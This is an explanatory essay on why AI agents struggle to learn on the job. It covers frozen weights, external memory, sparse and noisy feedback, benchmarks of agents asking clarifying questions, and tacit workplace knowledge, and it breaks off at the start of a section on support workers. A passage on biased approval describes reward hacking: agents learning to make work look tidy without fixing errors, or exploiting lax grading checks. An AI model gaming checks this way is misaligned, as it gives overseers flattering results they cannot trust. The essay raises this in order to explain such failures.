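# Learning on the Job in AI Agents: Why Months-Long Learning Remains Unsolved

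## What learning on the job asks of an AI agent

On-the-job learning is the knowledge and skill people gain by doing a job rather than by studying for it beforehand. Westermann, Bedard and Earley (2015) interviewed 30 partners at one of the four largest accounting firms for *Learning the "Craft" of Auditing* and concluded that auditors gain their technical knowledge primarily this way, from the people they work with on a client's audit. Computer scientists call the machine counterpart continual learning, in which a system improves from experience over a sequence of tasks without losing the abilities it already had.

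An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools in repeated steps. It opens files, runs programs and sends messages, using the result of each step to choose the next. Agents can now work on one assignment for hours, but they may be no better at a job in their sixth month than in their first week. Some commentators, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, see this missing ability to improve as a major bottleneck on the way to general-purpose AI. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts Patel's argument.

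### A tax accountant's first six months

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a graduate joins a mid-sized firm as a tax accountant in January. She knows the tax rules about as well as any beginner and could prepare a simple return on her first day. The firm gives her a restaurant group, a dental practice and roughly forty individuals as clients.

She spends her first weeks learning facts about clients. For example, the restaurant group closes its books in June, the dentist buys equipment on a personal card, and one owner's brother is on the payroll of two companies. Some of these facts are in last year's files, and the colleague who prepared those files knows the rest.

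She also has to learn the house procedures. *Walking the Talk?* (2022), an interview study of Dutch auditors, describes how audit firms rely on detailed manuals and review processes to prevent and catch errors. A tax practice has its own manual and reviews. The manual explains how to name a working paper and who must sign it, but doesn't mention that the office manager needs the list of late filers two weeks before the official date because the letters take that long.

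In March, a return she thought was finished comes back with eleven comments. One partner wants a source document behind every estimate. Another wants a single page of open questions at the front and reads little else. By April she knows what each partner wants. By May she has also started to notice warning signs: a mileage log in which every trip is a round number, a cash business whose sales fall while its purchases hold steady, a client who answers every question except one.

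What she learned between January and June is harder to describe. She can tell that a $400 discrepancy in one file deserves a phone call, because it suggests that the client has been treating an employee as a contractor, and that a $4,000 discrepancy in another is a timing difference that will resolve itself. Nobody gave her a rule for this, and she would struggle to write one. This is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without having written it down, and sometimes without being able to state it. *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise* (2018) reports that inexperienced auditors acquired more of it when the experienced auditors above them had more. This association is consistent with seniors passing on their knowledge but doesn't prove it, since strong seniors may simply end up with strong juniors.

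*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made of linked professional assignments, sorts the knowledge an agent could carry from one assignment to the next into five forms. Most of the accountant's lessons have a counterpart there. Client facts match data dependency, where earlier information becomes an input to later work. House procedures fall partly under tools and skills and partly under domain knowledge, which covers professional rules and conventions. Reviewers' preferences are user context. Warning signs belong to strategy, which includes both approaches that worked and pitfalls to avoid. Judgement about what matters has no category of its own. Strategy is the closest, but knowing which discrepancies to look for is different from knowing when one can be left alone.

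### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that each control how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The largest models have many billions of weights. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. Further rounds of training shape how the model behaves. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the weights using people's ratings of answers.

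All of this normally happens before release. Once a frontier model is in use, its weights stay fixed, and, as Transformer points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them. One reason to keep them fixed is that if every remark altered the model, malicious users could train it to behave badly, and well-meaning ones could gradually undo its original training.

Only the text that the model receives changes from one use to the next. That text has to fit in the context window, which is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can process at once. The instructions, tool descriptions, documents and conversation so far all take up part of this limited space. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in an engineering post that an agent running in a loop keeps producing material that might matter for the next step, so the contents of the context have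 to be selected again each time. The harness does most of this selection. It is the software around the model that builds its context, carries out its actions and stores anything that needs to be kept.

An AI agent works in sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anything that appears to be memory is text that the harness has loaded.

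Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, is one example of such loading. According to its documentation, two sets of files carry knowledge across sessions. People write the first set, which holds standing instructions such as naming conventions and test commands. The agent writes the second, which holds four kinds of notes: the user's role and working preferences, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing decisions and deadlines, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. At the start of a conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of the agent's notes, whichever limit comes first. The detailed notes stay on disk until the agent opens them.

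If such an agent did the accountant's job, its six months would consist of several hundred sessions, each starting from identical weights. The June session would differ from the January one only because the files had changed. The developer may release a better model in the meantime, and the agent's work may improve when the firm switches to it. But every customer would get that improvement, and it would not come specifically from the agent's work with the restaurant group or from the partner's eleven comments.

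### The update rule

Zhao and colleagues put continual learning into one line of notation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the agent's weights and s for its stored state, meaning whatever it retains outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience e covers the agent's actions, their results and any feedback, and it can include records from earlier updates. The procedure U turns the old weights, old state and new experience into new weights and new state. The subscript n counts updates rather than tasks, because one update can draw on a month of work and a single tax return can set off several updates.

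With frozen weights the rule shrinks to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and all the learning has to happen in s. Suppose the agent submits a return and the partner sends it back because an estimate has no source document behind it. The return, the steps that produced it and the partner's comment make up e. If the agent then writes "this partner wants a source for every estimate" into its notes, s has changed and θ has not. If it only corrects the return, neither has changed, and the partner will be typing the same comment next month.

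The notation doesn't specify who decides what U does. Zhao and colleagues distinguish five tiers. At the lowest, predefined rules determine which experience counts, when an update happens and how the agent reuses the result. At the second, the agent makes these choices itself as it works. At the third, it adapts its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without a new procedure from human designers. They place current products at the lowest tier, with early signs of the second, because the agent can choose what to save within a fixed workflow. The accountant works at the third tier without thinking about it. After a second file comes back to her, she starts a private list of review comments, which changes her own U.

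Not everyone would call note-taking learning. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights, and compares a chatbot with a database of past conversations to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Older neural network research also focused on changes to weights. The wider definition, which includes changes to either θ or s, seems better for judging agents at work, because the narrow one rules out learning in any agent with frozen weights, however much its work improves, and because human professionals also rely on checklists and old files. The worry behind the *Memento* comparison still applies under the wider definition, since a person who can only consult notes depends on having written the right ones and on looking at them in time.

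### Where a lesson can be kept

An agent has three places for the partner's comment about sources.

The easiest option is the context window, where the comment takes effect at once and needs no training. While the comment is there, the model can act on it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI demonstrated it on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020. When the session ends, the harness clears the window, and the comment is lost unless something has copied it elsewhere.

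An agent can store a lesson in external memory, which means files or databases outside the model. This memory survives the session, and people can inspect it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that a developer can export and trace to the session that produced them. Several agents can share a store, so one agent's lesson about the partner could reach every agent in the firm by the afternoon. In the update rule, notes and context both count as state outside the weights, but a note has no effect on the model until the harness or the agent brings it back into the context window. Learning can therefore fail when the agent writes the note or later, when it should read it.

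An agent does not have to look up a lesson stored in its weights. The lesson would shape its work the way six months of practice teach the accountant to spot a strange mileage log, so the weights are well suited to know-how that nobody can put into words. But storing a lesson there takes further training, and training the same weights on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities. Removing a lesson is also a problem, because nobody can open the weights and delete one partner's preference when she retires.

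### Three abilities that are easily confused

An agent that solves a difficult tax problem has shown capability, but not necessarily learning. It may have relied entirely on its training, and it may be no better at the next problem. More thinking time does not change this. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a model uses extra computation to search for or check an answer and retains nothing afterwards, its weights and state are unchanged.

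Endurance is the ability to work for a long time without losing track of the task. A large job may not fit in one context window, so the agent has to hand it over from session to session. Anthropic describes an experiment in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving notes for the next session. Because the agent uses external memory, endurance can be mistaken for learning, but these notes record the job's progress. An agent could use them perfectly to see that features one to nine exist and still build the tenth no better than the first.

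Learning, in the sense that matters for the accountant, means doing the tenth task better because of the first nine. Zhao and colleagues point out that files and records that persist between steps in a test environment let work continue, but don't by themselves show that the agent is becoming more capable. Recall is not enough either, because an agent might correctly say, when asked, that the partner wants a source for every estimate, and then hand in a return with unsourced estimates.

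An agent can have any combination of these abilities. A brilliant consultant who visits for a day is capable but has little chance to learn about the client. The new accountant is slower than the consultant in January but still worth hiring, because the firm expects her to improve by June.

### What would count as success

An agent learns on the job only if its experience causes its performance to improve. A rising score alone is weak evidence of this, since the later tasks may be easier. A better test compares the agent with a copy whose memory is wiped before each task. Zhao and colleagues describe such a comparison, which holds the model, tasks, feedback policy and budget fixed. The difference between the two scores is the memory gain. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its January returns right and 80% of its June returns, while the wiped copy goes from 60% to 75%. Then easier returns account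 for 15 points of the agent's 20-point rise, and memory accounts for the other 5.

The gain should also carry over to related work. An accountant who has learned to question the dentist's equipment purchases will also check an architect's more carefully. An agent that saves "the dentist buys equipment on a personal card" has a useful fact about one client, but it may or may not apply the lesson to other small practices whose owners mix their own money with the firm's. Applying a lesson too widely is also a failure. An agent that learns that the partner reads only the first page should still give her colleagues the full file they expect.

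Finally, an agent must learn new lessons without damaging its earlier skills. Training is the obvious danger, but notes can also do damage. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the agent follows long instruction files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Notes also go out of date. If the restaurant group moves its year-end from June to December and the old note stays in the file, the agent can make a mistake on a return that a newcomer reading only this year's papers would get right.

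## Feedback that is sparse, late and hard to attribute

The accountant's March return came back with eleven written comments, whereas an AI agent in training usually gets one number per attempt. Developers have made agents much better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each finished attempt and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method requires attempts that are easy to repeat and a trustworthy score, and much professional work offers neither.

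### Training on tasks that a program can check

*Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, sets out the standard form. The agent receives a task x and alternates between actions and the results that come back, until it has produced a complete record τ of the attempt. A verifier then assigns a reward R of 1 or 0, for example by running tests on the code that the agent wrote. Training adjusts the weights θ to raise the average reward over a large collection of tasks:

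J(θ) = E[R(x, τ)]

In a common version, the developer runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Suppose eight copies of an agent try to fix the same bug and two succeed. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. The procedure subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens the agent wrote in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. It leaves out tokens the agent didn't write, such as file contents and error messages.

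If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the group average and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will have at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight. The developer therefore needs either a great many attempts or an agent that is already fairly good at the task.

A software task suits this procedure. The developer can reset the code after every attempt and give all eight agents identical copies, so differences in the results come from what the agents did. The tests finish in minutes and give the same result every time they run on the same code.

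A law firm cannot do any of this with a lawsuit. It files one motion before one judge, the other side responds, and nobody can go back and try the motion that the partner rejected. The judgment may arrive two years later, and a weak case can win because a witness failed to appear.

A product launch gives faster results, since sales figures come in within days. The company might even try two prices in two cities, a rough substitute for identical copies. But the company changes the price, advertising and timing together, competitors react, and customers remember earlier launches.

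Many steps in an audit are easier to score because they have definite answers, such as whether the invoices add up to the figure in the ledger. The overall conclusion, that the accounts contain no serious misstatement, is much harder to score. If the accounts are accurate, a careless audit and a careful one both end in the same clean opinion. The difference can show only when something in the accounts is wrong, and even then it may take years to emerge or never emerge at all.

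### How much a verdict can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what anyone can learn from a pass or a fail. If p is the chance of success, the verdict on one project carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The ceiling is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 10% the verdict carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% about 0.08, because a failure that everyone expected tells the learner very little. The length of the project doesn't enter the formula, so a lawsuit that takes two years yields no more than a puzzle that takes a minute.

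*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with ordinary training on text, where a model can learn from every token, at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the training. An agent working at the edge of its ability may write a million tokens before it gets a single bit telling it whether it succeeded. Ord estimates that this lowers the most a model can learn per unit of computation by a factor on the order of a million. He adds that these figures are upper limits rather than measurements, and that a bit about success is nearly always useful, while a lot of internet text is not.

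*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, bases its reply on that last point. Predicting text gives the model a lot of information, most of it irrelevant to the task, while the few bits from a score all concern success. This would explain why reinforcement learning often brings strong gains in as few as ten updates. But the essay accepts that the method works only when the model is already close to the required behaviour. Each update also draws on many attempts, so the result gives little reason to expect that an agent could learn much from the ten cases it handles in a year.

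A statistical calculation makes the problem more concrete. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a new way of preparing cases succeeds 60% of the time when the old way succeeds 50% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of projects it needs under each approach is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

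That makes 770 projects in all. A firm that ran a hundred three-month projects at a time would need almost two years, and the law, the clients and the agent itself would probably change in that time. Larger differences take fewer projects to detect, and roughly 17 under each approach would be enough to tell 90% from 50%. A firm can therefore use verdicts to identify a terrible method fairly quickly, but many of the lessons that separate a good accountant from an adequate one make a difference of a few percentage points at most.

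### Patel's case that tasks must be "grindable"

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many parallel attempts against a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can be restarted.

Patel's test case is computer use, where an agent operates websites and ordinary desktop programs. The results are often easy to check, since an online order either went through or didn't. Yet computer use had improved much more slowly than programming and mathematics. Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good image data early in training, but he thinks people underrate the lack of a simulator. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Copies of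 popular websites would solve this, but building them took a lot of manual work. He expected rapid progress once AI systems could build the copies.

Federico Cassano, a researcher at the programming-tool company Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a training environment must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake one.

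The argument rests on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Patel writes in his companion essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas training a model can take hundreds or thousands of attempts per task. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though his figures give a ratio of 50,000 at ten trillion tokens and 500,000 at a hundred trillion.

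One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of this early training for us. Patel answers that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to store what a frontier model stores in terabytes of weights. He adds that a trained model still needs large amounts of data for each extra skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The second answer matters more for work because it concerns how much data a model needs to improve after its initial training. However, Patel also reports the optimists' view that models learn more and more efficiently within a session.

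### What has happened to computer use since

When Patel wrote, agents were already good at short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on the earlier OSWorld-Verified test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim while new emails change the facts, and their median length is about 1.6 hours. The same model completed 20.6% of them, and scored 54.8% when given partial credit for each requirement it met.

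Scores have risen since, but the tests differ, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Steel, which tracks benchmark results, listed the scores below in late November 2026, except for Anthropic's own figures for Opus 5, which come from a comparison by the software company Vellum. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also appears in OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
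|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, only tasks that work offline | Not given | 72.6% |

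The two rows for Opus 5 are eight points apart on full completion, so small differences between companies mean little. Even the lower figure is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 within months. Progress in computer use no longer looks stalled, though these agents still fail most of the long tasks. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents also fell well short of human performance on a new test across phones, desktops and the web.

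Whether this counts for or against Patel depends on how the companies improved their agents. If they trained on huge numbers of copied websites, the improvement is what he predicted. If the agents improved mainly because of training in programming and other fields, grindability matters less than he thought. The scores don't show which happened. The benchmark does show that copying websites is feasible, since its developers built 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, whose states a program can reset and score, but nobody has a comparable copy of a judge, a jury or a market.

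### What a written correction adds

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, but colleagues usually say more than "wrong". At Ord's rate of about 3 bits per token, a 20-token comment would carry about 60 bits and would also identify the mistake.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured the difference for agents with frozen weights. All three authors work at The Memory Company, which developed Spark, the external memory system in the study. Their agent served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks. It started without the bank's rules and had to search about 700 policy documents for them. It passed a task only if the bank's database ended in the correct state.

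The agent went through all 97 tasks four times under each condition. In the first condition, it kept nothing between rounds. In the second, it received a pass or fail result from a program after each conversation and wrote a lesson into its memory. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The agent could search its stored lessons in later conversations, but it never saw the answer while working on a task.

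With the open-weight model Mistral Large, the success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Of the 84 tasks the agent never solved without memory, it solved 5 at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%, so the benefit wasn't limited to a weaker model. The researchers didn't test Sonnet with verdicts alone because of the cost.

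Since the agent encountered each task four times, it may just have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that it stored general rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and that the simulated customer behaved differently each time. The rules also helped another model, Mistral Large, whose success rate rose to 28.9% when it used the memory that Sonnet had built.

However, first-round scores were about the same with and without memory, even though by the end of that round the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. The researchers think this is because each task depended on its own rule. The study therefore shows that corrections help when a similar case comes back, but not whether preparing nine tax returns would make the agent better at the tenth. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

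### Partial credit

Feedback can also become denser if someone checks the work along the way. *T1* (2026) describes training an agent to work from a computer's command line. Many tasks were too hard for it to complete, so under a pass/fail reward nearly every attempt scored zero, including those that met some of the requirements. The developers switched to rewarding the number of individual checks an attempt passed, which let the model learn from tasks it couldn't yet finish.

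An itemised list of errors is better feedback than a single grade. A task in OSWorld 2.0, for example, has about 27 checkpoints on average. If the agent sees only the total number passed, there are 28 possible scores, so the feedback can carry at most 4.8 bits. If it sees each result separately, the maximum rises to 27 bits, though the real amount would be lower because one mistake often causes several failures.

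However, someone has to write the checks for an agent's progress within a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and draws on more than 67,000 human annotations. Language models then judge whether the agent has met each subgoal. Unlike a final score, this method can separate an agent that clicks in the wrong place from one that wastes time on irrelevant actions.

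Rubrics extend this to tasks with no exact answer. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* says that about 100 users with relevant experience wrote the benchmark's tasks and the criteria for judging the results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80%. Graders can use a rubric to judge whether the agent chose a kindergarten that meets the family's stated needs, but the rubric doesn't measure whether the child is happy there months later.

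Partial credit has another weakness in professional work, where a single missing or wrong piece may make the whole result unusable. For example, a tax return with 26 correct entries but the wrong taxpayer's name would score well on most rubrics. On the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, full completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

### Finding the action that mattered

Even when feedback is correct, the agent still has to work out which earlier actions led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. *VICT* (2026) explains that the simplest form of reinforcement learning gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent wins a lawsuit after two hundred actions, training reinforces a pointless email as much as a skilled cross-examination. Over thousands of attempts, the effect of pointless emails averages out because they also appear in losing cases.

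Researchers have several ways to get clearer feedback on individual actions. One is to compare different actions taken from the same situation. Another is to return to an uncertain decision and try several continuations. VICT links particular actions to the parts of the final check that they satisfied. The first two approaches usually need situations that recur or that the developer can recreate, and the third needs a check with separate parts. All three are easier to apply to a software task than to a lawsuit.

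A human lawyer can learn from a single case. She reads the judgment, sees that the judge rejected the damages estimate because no expert supported it, and hires an expert next time. She doesn't need 385 cases because she already knows a lot about judges and evidence. A strong language model also knows a lot about law and could in principle make the same inference from one case. This seems to be the best reply to the bit-counting argument, which is based only on the verdict and leaves out everything else the learner sees and already knows.

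There is still little evidence that agents can reliably work out their own lessons from feedback. In the study by Tablan and colleagues, the agent that had to do so from verdicts solved only 5 of the 84 hardest tasks. In the corrections condition, after a failure, the harness compared the agent's actions with the correct ones and gave it a list of the differences. The harness therefore did much of the credit assignment for the agent, and few workplaces could supply such a list.

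GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, are more encouraging. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch post, says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI ran the test with its own harness and changed two settings. The result suggests that a current model can learn a new environment from few attempts, at least when the consequences of its actions appear almost immediately.

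### Practising on short tasks

Agents might not need practice on lawsuits if skills from shorter tasks carry over. Patel says the AI companies' main bet is that a model with enough practice on varied, checkable tasks will learn to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills wherever it works. He doubts this, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models can get worse when they handle longer contexts than those they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

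Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on short computer tasks but only 20.6% on long ones, so only part of its ability carried over. Agents failed mostly by dropping constraints, missing messages that arrived halfway through and guessing when they should have asked. Later models do better, so some of these failures were fixable, but nobody outside the companies knows how much practice on long tasks that took. On the theoretical side, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of a task, and that it remains unclear when a reward for the final outcome is enough.

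### Approval of work that is wrong

Feedback can also be wrong. Suppose a busy partner approves every correct return and half of the wrong ones. If half of all returns are correct, her approval or rejection carries about 0.31 bits of information about whether a return is correct, compared with 1 bit if she always judged accurately. Two methods that produce 50% and 60% correct returns would have approval rates of 75% and 80%. To tell them apart, the firm would need about 1,090 returns under each method, compared with 385 if the feedback were accurate.

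More data can make up for the partner's random oversights, but it makes things worse if her mistakes follow a pattern. If she tends to approve returns that look tidy, an agent that learns from her approval will learn to make returns tidy without fixing the errors in them. Programs that score an agent's work during training have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* checked its own scoring rules for such errors. One example was a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the program checked only the places along the way, an agent could get full credit for a driving route. The paper also looked for the opposite mistake, where a rigid check fails good work over a harmless difference in formatting.

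Tablan and colleagues avoided these problems by design. Their verdicts and corrections were always right and arrived as soon as the conversation ended, though they acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. Their agent treated each correction as a verified rule that it was not allowed to contradict or weaken. If later experience seemed to conflict with the rule, the agent had to write a separate note. This keeps the agent from wrongly overriding a true correction. But if a partner's correction is mistaken, it stays in place too, and every agent that shares the memory can repeat the mistake on the next client's return.

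## Knowledge that is private or never written down

Feedback helps an agent only after it has done some work. To get a task right the first time, the agent also needs knowledge about the workplace that no developer could have put into its training. Some of this knowledge is in private records, such as contracts, support tickets and past cases. Some was never written down, such as who really approves a budget, but people could explain it if asked. The rest is skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as an accountant's sense of which discrepancies deserve a phone call.

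### Private records

An agent can search private records if the company connects it to internal systems such as the wiki, the project tracker and the chat archive. The harness copies the passages the agent finds into the context window. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations, describes AI as already highly effective at combining written knowledge from several such sources. An agent can read every contract with a supplier in an afternoon, which gives it an advantage over any newcomer.

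Access rights limit what an agent can find. Companies restrict salaries, board papers and client files to the people who need them, and an agent that works for a junior employee should see no more than she does. Otherwise she could accidentally learn a colleague's salary by asking about next year's costs. But with this restriction, the agent may draft a budget without knowing about an office closure that makes the budget useless.

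Records also tend to leave out reasons. A contract may show a liability cap of $2 million without showing that the supplier accepted it only in exchange for faster payment. An agent that reuses the cap with the standard payment terms leaves out what the supplier got in return. The two sides may have agreed to this trade by phone, in which case the agent can't find it by searching the records.

Two files may also give different answers. Suppose the travel policy on the wiki allows business class on flights over six hours, and a later email from the finance director gives the threshold as eight. The email may have been a proposal that nobody adopted, so the agent can't simply trust the newer document and needs to ask someone who knows.

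### Facts that only colleagues know

A finance director may officially approve the budget, while everyone in the department knows that she signs whatever her deputy has already agreed to. A new employee learns this from colleagues over lunch. An agent could learn it by asking one question, but only if it realises that it is missing something and finds the right person to ask in time.

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested whether an agent could find the right person to ask. The agent had to document a company data table, starting from the table's name, its columns and the company's hierarchy. It questioned junior employees first, scored its draft out of ten after each answer, and moved on to anyone a colleague recommended. In 864 simulations across companies of different sizes and structures,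 the agent recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without speaking to the one specialist. But language models played all the employees, who had no deadlines and no reason to withhold information. Each missing fact also belonged to a known column, so the agent could tell which information was missing.

Gaps are usually harder to spot. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a stop has to be. Other tasks contain contradictory instructions. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three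 attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is large partly because an agent fails the whole task if it misses a single gap. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, it would resolve all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time, assuming its chances on each gap were independent. Pass rates therefore understate how often agents ask useful questions. Still, no model resolved even half of the gaps in the programming tasks.

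Asking about everything is no solution, since colleagues have their own work to do. Trinh and colleagues therefore measure recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant, and combine them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four gaps out of five but asks 50 questions has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and a score of 14.5%. The agent also can't ask all its questions at the start. When Opus 4.6 saw only the task description and not the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

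This weakness may not last. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for good questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and databases. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released newer models since the test. The harness may matter too, and *AM-Bench* (2026) aims to measure its effect by running different models in different harnesses on 48 tasks, each with six incomplete versions.

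An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection made by removing information from complete instructions. Instead of letting the agent ask, they gave it the missing information at a fixed point in the task. In one set of tasks, agents solved 40% if they never learned the exact goal and 80% if they knew it from the start, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through solved 78%, but this fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths.

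The explanation is that the agent has already built on a wrong assumption. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact, the value of learning that fact is at most

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

The real value can be lower, even negative, because the agent also has to reconcile new information with work it has already done. Agents that were nine tenths of the way through a task when they learned which data to use succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never found out. In programming tasks, however, learning about a missing rule at the same point raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of these averages cover only a handful of cases, so the figures are rough.

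When agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value. Both this study and HiL-Bench treat each task separately, so they don't show whether an agent would remember the answer a month later or ask the same colleague again.

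Real colleagues may also prefer not to answer. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that workers start withholding knowledge when they expect others to reuse it against them. The deputy who really controls the budget may not want that written down, especially in the memory of a system that could take over part of her job.

An agent could avoid the awkward question by watching what people do. If the director approves requests within an hour when the deputy has commented on them and lets the others wait for weeks, fifty past requests are enough to reveal the pattern. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that records of people's work may expose procedures nobody has described, and that repeated decisions to accept or reject something reveal judgement. They also note that Meta has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents.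 Even these recordings would miss a conversation in the corridor, and they show what someone did but not which alternatives she considered and rejected.

### Skill that people cannot fully explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the words "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face but cannot list the features that make it recognisable. Asking an expert questions can therefore reveal only part of what they know.

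The economist David Autor gave the problem its modern name in his 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Traditional software follows rules that a programmer has written, so a task is hard to automate if the people who do it cannot explain the rules they follow. This helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping calculations long before they could write a tactful email.

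Machine learning can get around the paradox because a model can learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. The model can imitate records of skilled work, or it can practise and receive corrections, but both methods need enough examples.

### What a model learned from support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides evidence that a model can learn the practices of the best workers and spread them to others. The study covered 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a large business software company. They answered questions from small business owners in the United States by text chat, and a typical chat took 40 minutes.

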